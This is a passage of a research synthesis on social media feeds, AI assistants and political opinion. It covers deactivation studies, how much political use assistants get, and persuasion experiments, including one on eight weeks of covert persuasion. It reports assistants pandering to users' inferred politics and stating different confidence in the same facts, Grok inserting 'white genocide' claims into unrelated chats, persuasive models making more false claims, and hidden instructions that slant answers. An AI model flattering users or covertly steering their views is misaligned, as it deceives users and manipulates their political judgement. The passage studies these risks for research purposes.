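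The French null result is less precise than the American one. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of roughly 0.14 to 0.18 SD, so it could easily have missed the 0.10 SD effect from 2018. Participants may also have kept checking their feeds. In a survey between the two rounds of voting, only 35% to 38% of those paid to leave said they had not checked their feed at all. However, the survey company monitored the accounts, and some people may have misunderstood the question. If only 36% had left and the others had not changed their habits, an average effect of 0.14 SD would require an effect of 0.39 SD on those who left.

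*Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a far broader comparison that is now under way. The plan was for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks, with data collection running through 2026. *Nature* accepted the design before there were any results, so its decision could not depend on how striking they were.

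### Trends across decades, ages and countries

Facebook opened in 2004, and Twitter ranked tweets chronologically until 2016. If affective polarisation in the United States had grown at a steady 0.021 SD a year, it would have risen by about 0.55 SD between 1978 and 2004, before either platform existed, and by another 0.34 SD from 2004 to 2020. Something other than feeds must have caused the earlier rise, and may also have contributed to the later one. But 0.021 SD is an average, so it cannot be used to tell whether growth sped up once feeds arrived, or whether it would have slowed without them.

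In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined eight measures of polarisation from surveys between 1996 and 2016. Polarisation rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media much less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeds drove most of the increase.

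Feeds could still have made a smaller contribution, however. Suppose television raised polarisation by 0.3 SD among older people and 0.1 SD among younger people, while feeds added 0.02 SD and 0.1 SD. Polarisation would still have risen more among older people (0.32 against 0.20 SD), even though feeds caused half of the increase among younger people. Older people without accounts could also feel the effects of social media indirectly, through politicians and television programmes that respond to it.

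In *Cross-country trends in affective polarization* (2024), the same economists examined 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. Polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Social media spread in all of them, so its arrival alone cannot explain why the trends went in opposite directions. Social media could still have made polarisation higher than it would otherwise have been, even in the countries where polarisation fell. The same feed might also have more effect in a country with two hostile parties than in one where several parties govern together.

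National conditions seem to affect how much hostility people encounter online. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries, found that people in less equal and less democratic societies reported more hostility. This is a correlation, and it concerns the hostility people encounter rather than their feelings about parties.

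The most comprehensive review, by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), covered 496 studies of digital media and democracy. Studies of autocracies and emerging democracies more often linked digital media to benefits such as greater political participation, while studies of established democracies more often linked it to polarisation, populism and falling trust. Most of this research was correlational, so the link to polarisation may arise because people who are already polarised use social media more. The review also covered many kinds of digital media besides ranked feeds.

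### What happened when platforms and mobile internet arrived

When a technology reaches some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to politics, researchers can get better evidence of cause by checking whether opinion changes first in those places. Facebook, for instance, opened to American colleges in stages, but the best-known study of that expansion, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), measured students' mental health, not their politics.

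*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studies the spread of fast mobile internet across 116 countries. Its arrival reduced people's approval of their government, except where the state censored the internet. In Europe, populist parties gained votes as it spread. The technology may have moved opinion against whoever was in power, which is different from driving two sides apart.

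Melnikov's *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (2021) found that US Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative after 3G arrived in their area. This divergence largely did not occur among social media users. Active users from both parties moved towards the Democrats, while less active people moved towards the Republicans. A researcher who looked only at the average gap between the parties could easily have blamed social media for it.

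The clearest sign that a platform and its ranking can have opposite effects comes from Twitter. The service took off after a 2007 festival in Texas, and the home counties of early users who attended had more Twitter users for years afterwards. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2024) used these differences between counties to estimate that Twitter lowered the Republican vote share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, probably because its content was mostly liberal and persuaded some moderates to oppose Trump. In 2020, Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased the reach of Republican legislators more than that of Democratic ones. These findings are compatible, because a ranking can favour the right relative to a chronological feed while the platform still exposes people to more content from the left. A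 deactivation or roll-out study would measure the sum of the two effects, so it could find little change even if the ranking had a substantial effect.

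## How much politics people bring to assistants, and what the answers say

A small share of requests to assistants are political, and most of those are for information or help with a text, not an opinion. The answers tend to be more moderate than committed partisans' views, but they also shift towards what the user seems to believe. An assistant can therefore pull left-wing and right-wing users towards the centre while giving them noticeably different accounts of the same issue.

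A feed shows political posts to people who opened it for other reasons, but an assistant mostly discusses politics when the user brings it up. Records of what people ask an assistant therefore show how often it could influence their political views.

### Four million public conversations

The largest study of such records, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. WildChat holds conversations from public ChatGPT-based services whose users had agreed to the release of their data. LMSYS-Chat comes from a website where people compare models. ShareChat consists of conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public through a link.

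| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3,176,122 | 991,075 | 129,337 |
| Share with political content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Share of political conversations in which the user states an opinion | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.8% |

Across all three, 3.9% of conversations had political content. ShareChat supplies 3% of the conversations but about 14% of the political ones, presumably because people like to share political exchanges. Without it, the overall figure would be about 3.4%.

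Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one of the user's messages dealt with government or public power, which includes questions about taxes, courts and immigration forms. Language models classified the messages. In a test on 3,000 messages, they caught 92% of those that human coders considered political, but the coders disagreed with 23% of the models' political labels. The figures for these collections are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

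About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation. Another 13% asked for help with writing, and 12% asked the assistant to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. Elections were the topic of 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or roughly one in 600 of all its conversations.

In WildChat, political content appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Longer conversations have more chances to include a political message. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, 25% of eleven-message conversations would include at least one. The increase alone is therefore weak evidence for Zu's interpretation that people work through political problems with an assistant instead of just looking up facts.

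American users' conversations with chatbots became more political and more opinionated after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Zu compared WildChat conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the race on 6 November. Among American users, the share of conversations with political content rose by 3.9 percentage points. Within those, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Outside the United States, political content rose by 1 point and the other two measures did not detectably change.

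The rise in opinions was just as large in American conversations about political topics other than the election, so it did not come only from people discussing the result. However, the records don't show whether the same people became more opinionated or a more opinionated group used the service that day. The study did not examine the assistant's replies, so it is not evidence that those replies changed anyone's views.

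### Claude before and during the 2026 midterms

WildChat covers only people who found a separate website and consented to publication. Records from a company's own product avoid that problem but cover only its customers. The most detailed public figures on politics come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data Anthropic had released for April and May 2026. Anthropic then published its own figures in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), based on 250,000 conversations from a single week, and in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

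| Period in 2026 | Conversations counted | Share of US conversations with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April and May | Politics or public records as the main subject | about 0.5% |
| One week, reported in October | Any that touch on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Election Day | Any that touch on politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
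| Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | more than 5% |

The first two figures differ more than tenfold, mainly because they count different things. In the spring data, each conversation has one main subject out of 189, and geopolitics and taxes have their own categories. A student's essay on housing policy might fall under homework there but count as political in the October analysis.

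Between that week and Election Day, the share about elections or voting rose by at least 4.5 percentage points, while the broad political share rose by a little over 4. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from questions about the election itself. A smaller effect appeared in the spring. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later. Only two of the 210 subjects that Free Systems checked rose more in those eight states.

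The election-related share of use on Election Day 2026 was several times the figure Anthropic gave for the 2024 election, but the two figures are too different to show how much the share has grown. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% of all use in the weeks before the vote, whereas the 2026 figure covers only Election Day. The 2024 figure also included business customers and users outside the United States. According to Anthropic, more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election.

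Few users asked Claude whom or what to vote for. In the October analysis, they did so in about 0.01% of conversations, which would be around 25 in a sample of 250,000. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But on Election Day, people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for; Claude declined at first.

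An assistant could have more influence in such contests than its small share of political use suggests, because voters have usually heard little about the candidates from anyone else. A reader of Free Systems' article commented that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought out may affect them more than the same information in a feed.

### Shares of people and shares of conversations

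Surveys produce much larger numbers because they count people. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% of them said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

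This is compatible with elections being the subject of 0.5% of conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 200 conversations with an assistant in a month, and 21 of them ask about a candidate once. Then 21% of the people have used an assistant for the election, but only about 0.1% of the conversations are about it.

Other surveys give different figures because their questions differ. A May poll reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of respondents were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 53% for social media. That question excluded other kinds of AI, such as the summaries above search results. Before the 2024 election, 5% of adults expected to use a chatbot to learn about the presidential candidates, according to NewsNation's *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024*.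 The three polls are worded differently, but the rise is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

Following the news is also a separate use of assistants, and someone who never gets news from one may still ask it to explain a ballot measure. Zu cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a small minority of Americans said they used chatbots for news or political information. Zu also cites 2026 Reuters Institute research in several countries, which found such use uneven and largely practical.

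None of these numbers measures the share of a population's political information that comes from assistants. WildChat leaves out anyone who did not want their conversations released, and Claude's users may ask about different things from ChatGPT's. Conversation counts also don't distinguish between many people asking once and a few asking constantly. Surveys can cover the whole public, but they depend on people's memories, their intentions and whether they recognise a tool as AI.

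Even a small share of messages can amount to a lot of political talk. OpenAI reported that people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so if 1% were political, that would have been 180 million a week. Zu notes Meta's estimate that political content made up about 6% of what Americans saw on Facebook in 2020. We can infer little from these two percentages about which technology has more influence, because scrolling past a post is not equivalent to having a conversation.

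### The direction of the answers

Whether this use moves opinion in one direction, brings people together or drives them apart depends partly on how the assistants' answers compare with what users already think. In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* made this comparison for the most widely used chatbots in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source as the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

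Every chatbot tested steered users away from the most extreme positions and towards more moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok steered them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. This was still true on average when the chatbots knew the user's political leanings.

Which way an assistant's answers push a user depends on the user's starting opinion. Suppose the answers average −0.1 on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). They would pull most people slightly to the left, including everyone in the exact centre, but would pull someone at −0.8 to the right. Answers at 0.1 would pull most people slightly to the right, but would pull someone at 0.8 to the left. If everybody used the same centre-left assistant and moved towards its answers, the average opinion could shift left even as fewer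 people held extreme views.

Burn-Murdoch's results are evidence of the direction in which the answers push people, but not of how far anyone moves, because the survey data record people's opinions rather than the effect of a conversation on them. A moderate answer can also be inaccurate, since the midpoint between two camps may be wrong on a question such as whether a vaccine causes a particular disease. On such questions, his finding that the answers move closer to expert views is more reassuring than their moderation.

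### Answers that adapt to the user

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok that seems to point the other way. The researchers had language models play users with various political outlooks and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the assistants. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the assistants had to infer it from what the users said.

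Both assistants adapted to the simulated users' apparent politics by agreeing with and validating them, recommending different news sources, and expressing different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the assistant moved quickly towards the user's initial view, and it moved most strongly with extreme users. In some cases it went on to encourage real-world action in line with the user's views.

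The 60% to 90% range describes how often the assistants moved towards the user, so a slight softening counts the same as complete agreement. If an assistant's position wandered at random, about half of the conversations would end closer to the user, so 60% would be much weaker evidence of adaptation than 90%. The differences in confidence about identical facts are more troubling, because no change of topic or emphasis can explain them.

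Simulated users let researchers run many comparable conversations, but they may argue more persistently than real people. In WildChat, users stated an opinion in only 8.2% of political conversations. Someone who asks when the polls close gives an assistant little to adapt to, although its memory of earlier chats could provide cues about the user's views.

### How both findings can be true

Burn-Murdoch compared the answers with the user's own views, while *AI Pandering* compared the answers that different users received and tracked how answers changed during a conversation. An answer can move towards a user's views and still be more moderate than those views.

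A simple formula shows how. Let $m$ be the assistant's answer when it knows nothing about the user, $x$ the user's opinion, and $s$ the share of the gap between them that the assistant closes by adapting. Its answer is then

$$a = m + s\,(x - m)$$

If $s$ is 0, everyone gets the same answer, and if $s$ is 1, each user gets an answer that exactly matches their own view. The table uses invented values, with $m$ at −0.1 and two users at −0.8 and 0.8.

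| | Answer to left-wing user | Answer to right-wing user | Gap between answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation ($s$ = 0) | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Early in the conversation ($s$ = 0.2) | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Later in the conversation ($s$ = 0.6) | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

An audit would find that the assistant panders, because its answers move towards each user's position and the gap between the answers triples during the conversation. Yet every answer is closer to the centre than the position of the user who receives it, as Burn-Murdoch found. The formula also gives a bigger shift for extreme users, even when $s$ is the same for everyone, because they start further from $m$.

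If people move a little towards what they read, the pull on each user is proportional to $(1-s)(m-x)$, where $m$ is the assistant's own position, $x$ is the user's, and $s$ is how far the assistant adapts its answers to the user. Raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 would therefore weaken the pull towards the assistant's position by 60%. Two users with different views would still converge, but more slowly. They would diverge only if the assistant went further than the user ($s > 1$), or if agreement itself made people more extreme or more certain.

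Neither study settles whether $s$ ever exceeds 1. Burn-Murdoch's averages suggest that it usually doesn't, even for hardliners. But *AI Pandering* reports encouragement to act, which suggests that $s$ might exceed 1 in some long conversations with extreme users. An average could easily hide a small number of those. To find out, researchers would need to place the user's opinion and each successive answer on the same scale.

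The effect on opinion also depends on what the person would have read otherwise. An answer at 0.44 is moderate for the right-wing user in the table. It would be a moderating influence if it replaced a partisan website at 0.9, but if it replaced a balanced article at 0, the user would be reading something closer to what they already believed.

### Testing assistants for political slant

Companies also test whether assistants treat both sides equally well. In November 2025, Anthropic published an automated test of what it calls political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) describes the aim as treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". According to Fortune, the results suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the company's newest model, did at least as well as its competitors.

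Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, particularly since the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time. But Anthropic open-sourced the test, so other developers can check the findings or run the test on their own models.

An assistant can treat users equally without holding a fixed position. If it wrote equally enthusiastic replies to a socialist and a nationalist, it could pass a test of equal quality while pandering to both. Giving everyone the same centre-left answer would be slanted without being pandering. A single score cannot capture both slant, which is the position of $m$ in the formula above, and pandering, which is the size of $s$.

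Tests based on policy positions also miss much of what people ask for. In most of the political messages in Zu's data, people wanted information, and an explanation can favour one side without taking a position, through the facts it includes or the sources it recommends. A more realistic test would use common questions, such as what a ballot measure would do, and vary only the clues about the user's politics. Readers from both parties could then judge the answers without knowing which user had received them.

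## Persuasion by assistants: single conversations and eight weeks of ordinary use

A chatbot instructed to persuade can shift someone's view on a policy by about ten points out of 100 in a single conversation, though most of the shift fades within months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that when people used a chatbot for their own purposes, eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Most earlier studies paid people to have the conversation, so they measured the effect of persuasion once it had started but not how often it would start.

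### Conversations designed to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position.

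A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 7, so the conversation was 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the user increased persuasion by less than one point. But the instruction to provide facts also lowered accuracy. With it, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

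AI systems can now out-persuade human experts in this kind of conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more. Its main advantage seems to have been that it wrote more, averaging 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

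Other experiments found less of an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher. In a second experiment, on three issues, chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

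The instructions may explain much of this difference. Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to build rapport and listen actively, as canvassers do. A typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the AI in the contest with debaters wrote in a single reply. In the 2025 British experiments, chatbots given instructions based on canvassing were also less persuasive than those simply told to persuade.

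### Voters and conspiracy believers

Hause Lin and colleagues tried to change how people felt about candidates by having more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model before the 2024 election. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the model moved people by a couple of points out of 100, which was substantially more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement.

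The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Voters probably had weaker views on the measure than on Trump. As in the British experiments, models that used evidence were more persuasive. The models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it, using evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

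*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found that the article and the published analysis screened participants by different rules. The researchers told Retraction Watch that the findings held up when they reanalysed the data (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Their corrected record, published in September 2026, includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still gives a reduction of about 20%. Velez and colleagues also cite a review of nine trials in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 SD, so the result no longer depends on one study.

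### How much of the shift remains

Several of these teams surveyed their participants again later.

| Experiment | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of the shift remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policy issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Several weeks | About a third |
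| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Most or all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK policy issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In its original report on the conspiracy study, Nieman Lab quoted the researchers as saying the effect had "persisted undiminished". Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because the chatbot gave people reasons to reject a specific factual claim, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy issue.

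The longest follow-up, in the 2026 study, is the most relevant to opinion drift. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The shift doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% remained after one month and the shift kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would be left after five months. The observed 14% suggests that a small part of the shift fades much more slowly. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and issues.

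Some effects persisted, which is also evidence that participants were not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But changes in behaviour may be harder to sustain than changes in opinion. In the same 2026 study, one conversation substantially increased donations to a charity but had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks as immediately after the conversation. But the experiment included only about 50 people, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

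### Slanted suggestions while people write

An assistant can also influence people who haven't asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted the opinions these participants expressed, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

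A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position after they wrote with biased autocomplete. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on the 2023 experiment, told the magazine that few people realise an AI tool is pushing them towards a view.

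*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. It studied how people wrote with an opinionated assistant and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Writers began to evaluate and build on the assistant's suggestions instead of searching their memories for ideas. Someone who would have thought of two arguments against a policy may therefore spend that time developing the assistant's argument for it.

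AI writing help may also change what readers think the writer believes. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs giving political opinions, with and without an AI model's help. Another 11,091 people judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones the AI had helped with, and its help distorted their impressions of the writers' views. If this happened often, people could misjudge public opinion even if none of the writers had changed their minds.

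These experiments are closer to ordinary use than a debate with a chatbot, because people often ask assistants for help with writing, sometimes about politics. But the researchers chose the topic, and in the experiments that measured attitudes they also built in the slant. Those experiments show that a slanted assistant can influence people who use it to write about politics. They don't show how slanted commercial assistants are or how often people use them for such writing.

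### What these experiments guarantee

In all of these studies, the researchers made sure people encountered the persuasive content. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, they could have closed the chat or asked about something else.

Following the political scientist John Zaller, Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as having two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment measures the second step, because the researchers make sure that participants receive the message. Suppose an experiment gives everyone a conversation and finds that it shifts opinions by an average of 10 points. If only 2% of a population would ever have that conversation, the average shift across the population would be 0.2 points.

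Reaching voters with a message is expensive. Including that cost, Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional methods. However, campaigns can reach far more people through conventional methods.

A company with millions of users does not have to pay to reach them. It could instruct its assistant to slant its answers on a topic, and each user would encounter the slant whenever that topic came up. In May 2025, xAI's Grok inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects such as baseball. These insertions were easy to notice, so Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach.

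### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice conversations and a phone version. They emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined. To make switching easier, participants could upload a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. For the first four weeks, participants used the new assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that it would be familiar before the main experiment.

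The target was people's opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every person with no conditions. The researchers chose UBI because they wanted an issue on which opinions should be relatively easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas. UBI also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation.

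In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The 1,422 people in the covert group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. Another 1,106 used the same assistant without that instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

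Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to mention UBI in passing when a conversation already touched on a related subject, and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if there was no natural opening. The researchers had a second AI model check each mention, and their software removed closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

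The survey measured opinions with three questions on a five-point scale. One asked about a payment of $1,500 a month, which the researchers also treated as a hypothetical ballot measure.

| Effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of UBI, in SD (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion of UBI, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
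| Hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Sense that the assistant was trying to persuade, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Sense that the assistant was biased, in SD | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, right at the usual threshold. The interval rules out an effect a fifth or more as large as that of the overt conversation. Because both estimates come from the same pool of participants, differences between paid survey-takers and other voters cannot explain why the covert effect was smaller.

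The timing of the surveys exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks before their survey. If 40% of the overt effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 British experiments, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the covert effect. They had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. There is therefore no direct evidence on how long either effect lasted.

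### Why so little persuasion got through

The researchers had expected the assistant to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of them. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to a daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention, but UBI still came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations. The researchers estimate that reaching that many people without the new features would have taken 11 more weeks.

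The assistant would have had even fewer chances to influence opinion on an issue such as abortion, which was the subject of 0.04% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

Many mentions were also too mild to count as persuasion, especially those against UBI, which often began by acknowledging its benefits. Participants in the covert group averaged about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues divide the average effect by that increase to estimate an effect of 0.068 SD on the people the arguments reached, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. If milder mentions also changed people's opinions, the clear arguments had a smaller effect than this.

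The people whom the covert arguments reached moved a fifth as much as those in the overt conversation, who moved by about 0.36 SD. Failure to receive an argument roughly halved the covert effect, and a weaker response among those who did receive one reduced it about fivefold.

That response was probably weaker partly because the messages were short. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. The user was also thinking about something else, such as a job application or a household budget, and had little reason to reconsider UBI.

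A pilot on the same platform suggests that covert instructions work much better when people discuss the target topic at length. In July, the researchers had randomly assigned all 4,423 participants to an assistant that either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

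Fading may also have weakened the UBI result. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before their final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this estimate as causal, because they defined the group afterwards by how people had used the assistant.

### Repetition and dose

Small influences could cause opinion drift if they add up. The researchers asked one UBI question in each of seven weekly surveys during the experiment and found no significant effect in any week. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend.

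This rules out rapid build-up but is weak evidence against slow build-up. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, so a steady rise from zero to 0.034 would have been hard to see. Many participants also did not encounter their first mention until the last three weeks.

People who received more arguments did not move further either. The researchers predicted how many openings each person would provide by replaying their earlier conversations through the modified assistant. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings.

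But a study of this size could easily have missed a dose effect. An average of 1.2 persuasive conversations produced a shift of 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation. If each conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the test was too imprecise to detect a difference that small. The range of doses was also narrow, because hardly anyone had the dozens of persuasive conversations that might accumulate over years.

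An experiment on repetition would need people to have several persuasive conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides such data from 770 Italian adults, who talked with the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety and health misinformation. The study measured persuasion after every session, so researchers can check whether later conversations add to the effect of the first or merely repeat it.

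### What users noticed

Even these brief insertions made the assistant seem slightly more biased. People in the covert group were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. All three differences were only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.049). The covert group did not trust the assistant any less and sent about as many messages as the other participants, though they had a financial incentive to keep using it.

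A company could have its assistant mention politics more often or argue harder, but people would then be more likely to notice. In the overt conversation, people's sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them was about twelve times as large. Persuasion can still work when people notice it, since the overt conversation was also by far the more effective. But users might leave, or resist an assistant they see as politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found such resistance in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics.

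Users may also like overtly persuasive replies less. Velez and colleagues took messages that had led to a covert mention, generated overtly persuasive replies to them, and scored both the new and original replies with a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. The original, covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. A company that wanted its assistant to persuade more would therefore risk making it less appealing.

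A covert instruction has to affect the assistant's answers, so auditors outside the company could also detect a change by regularly asking it the same questions, even if no individual user noticed.

### How far the result applies

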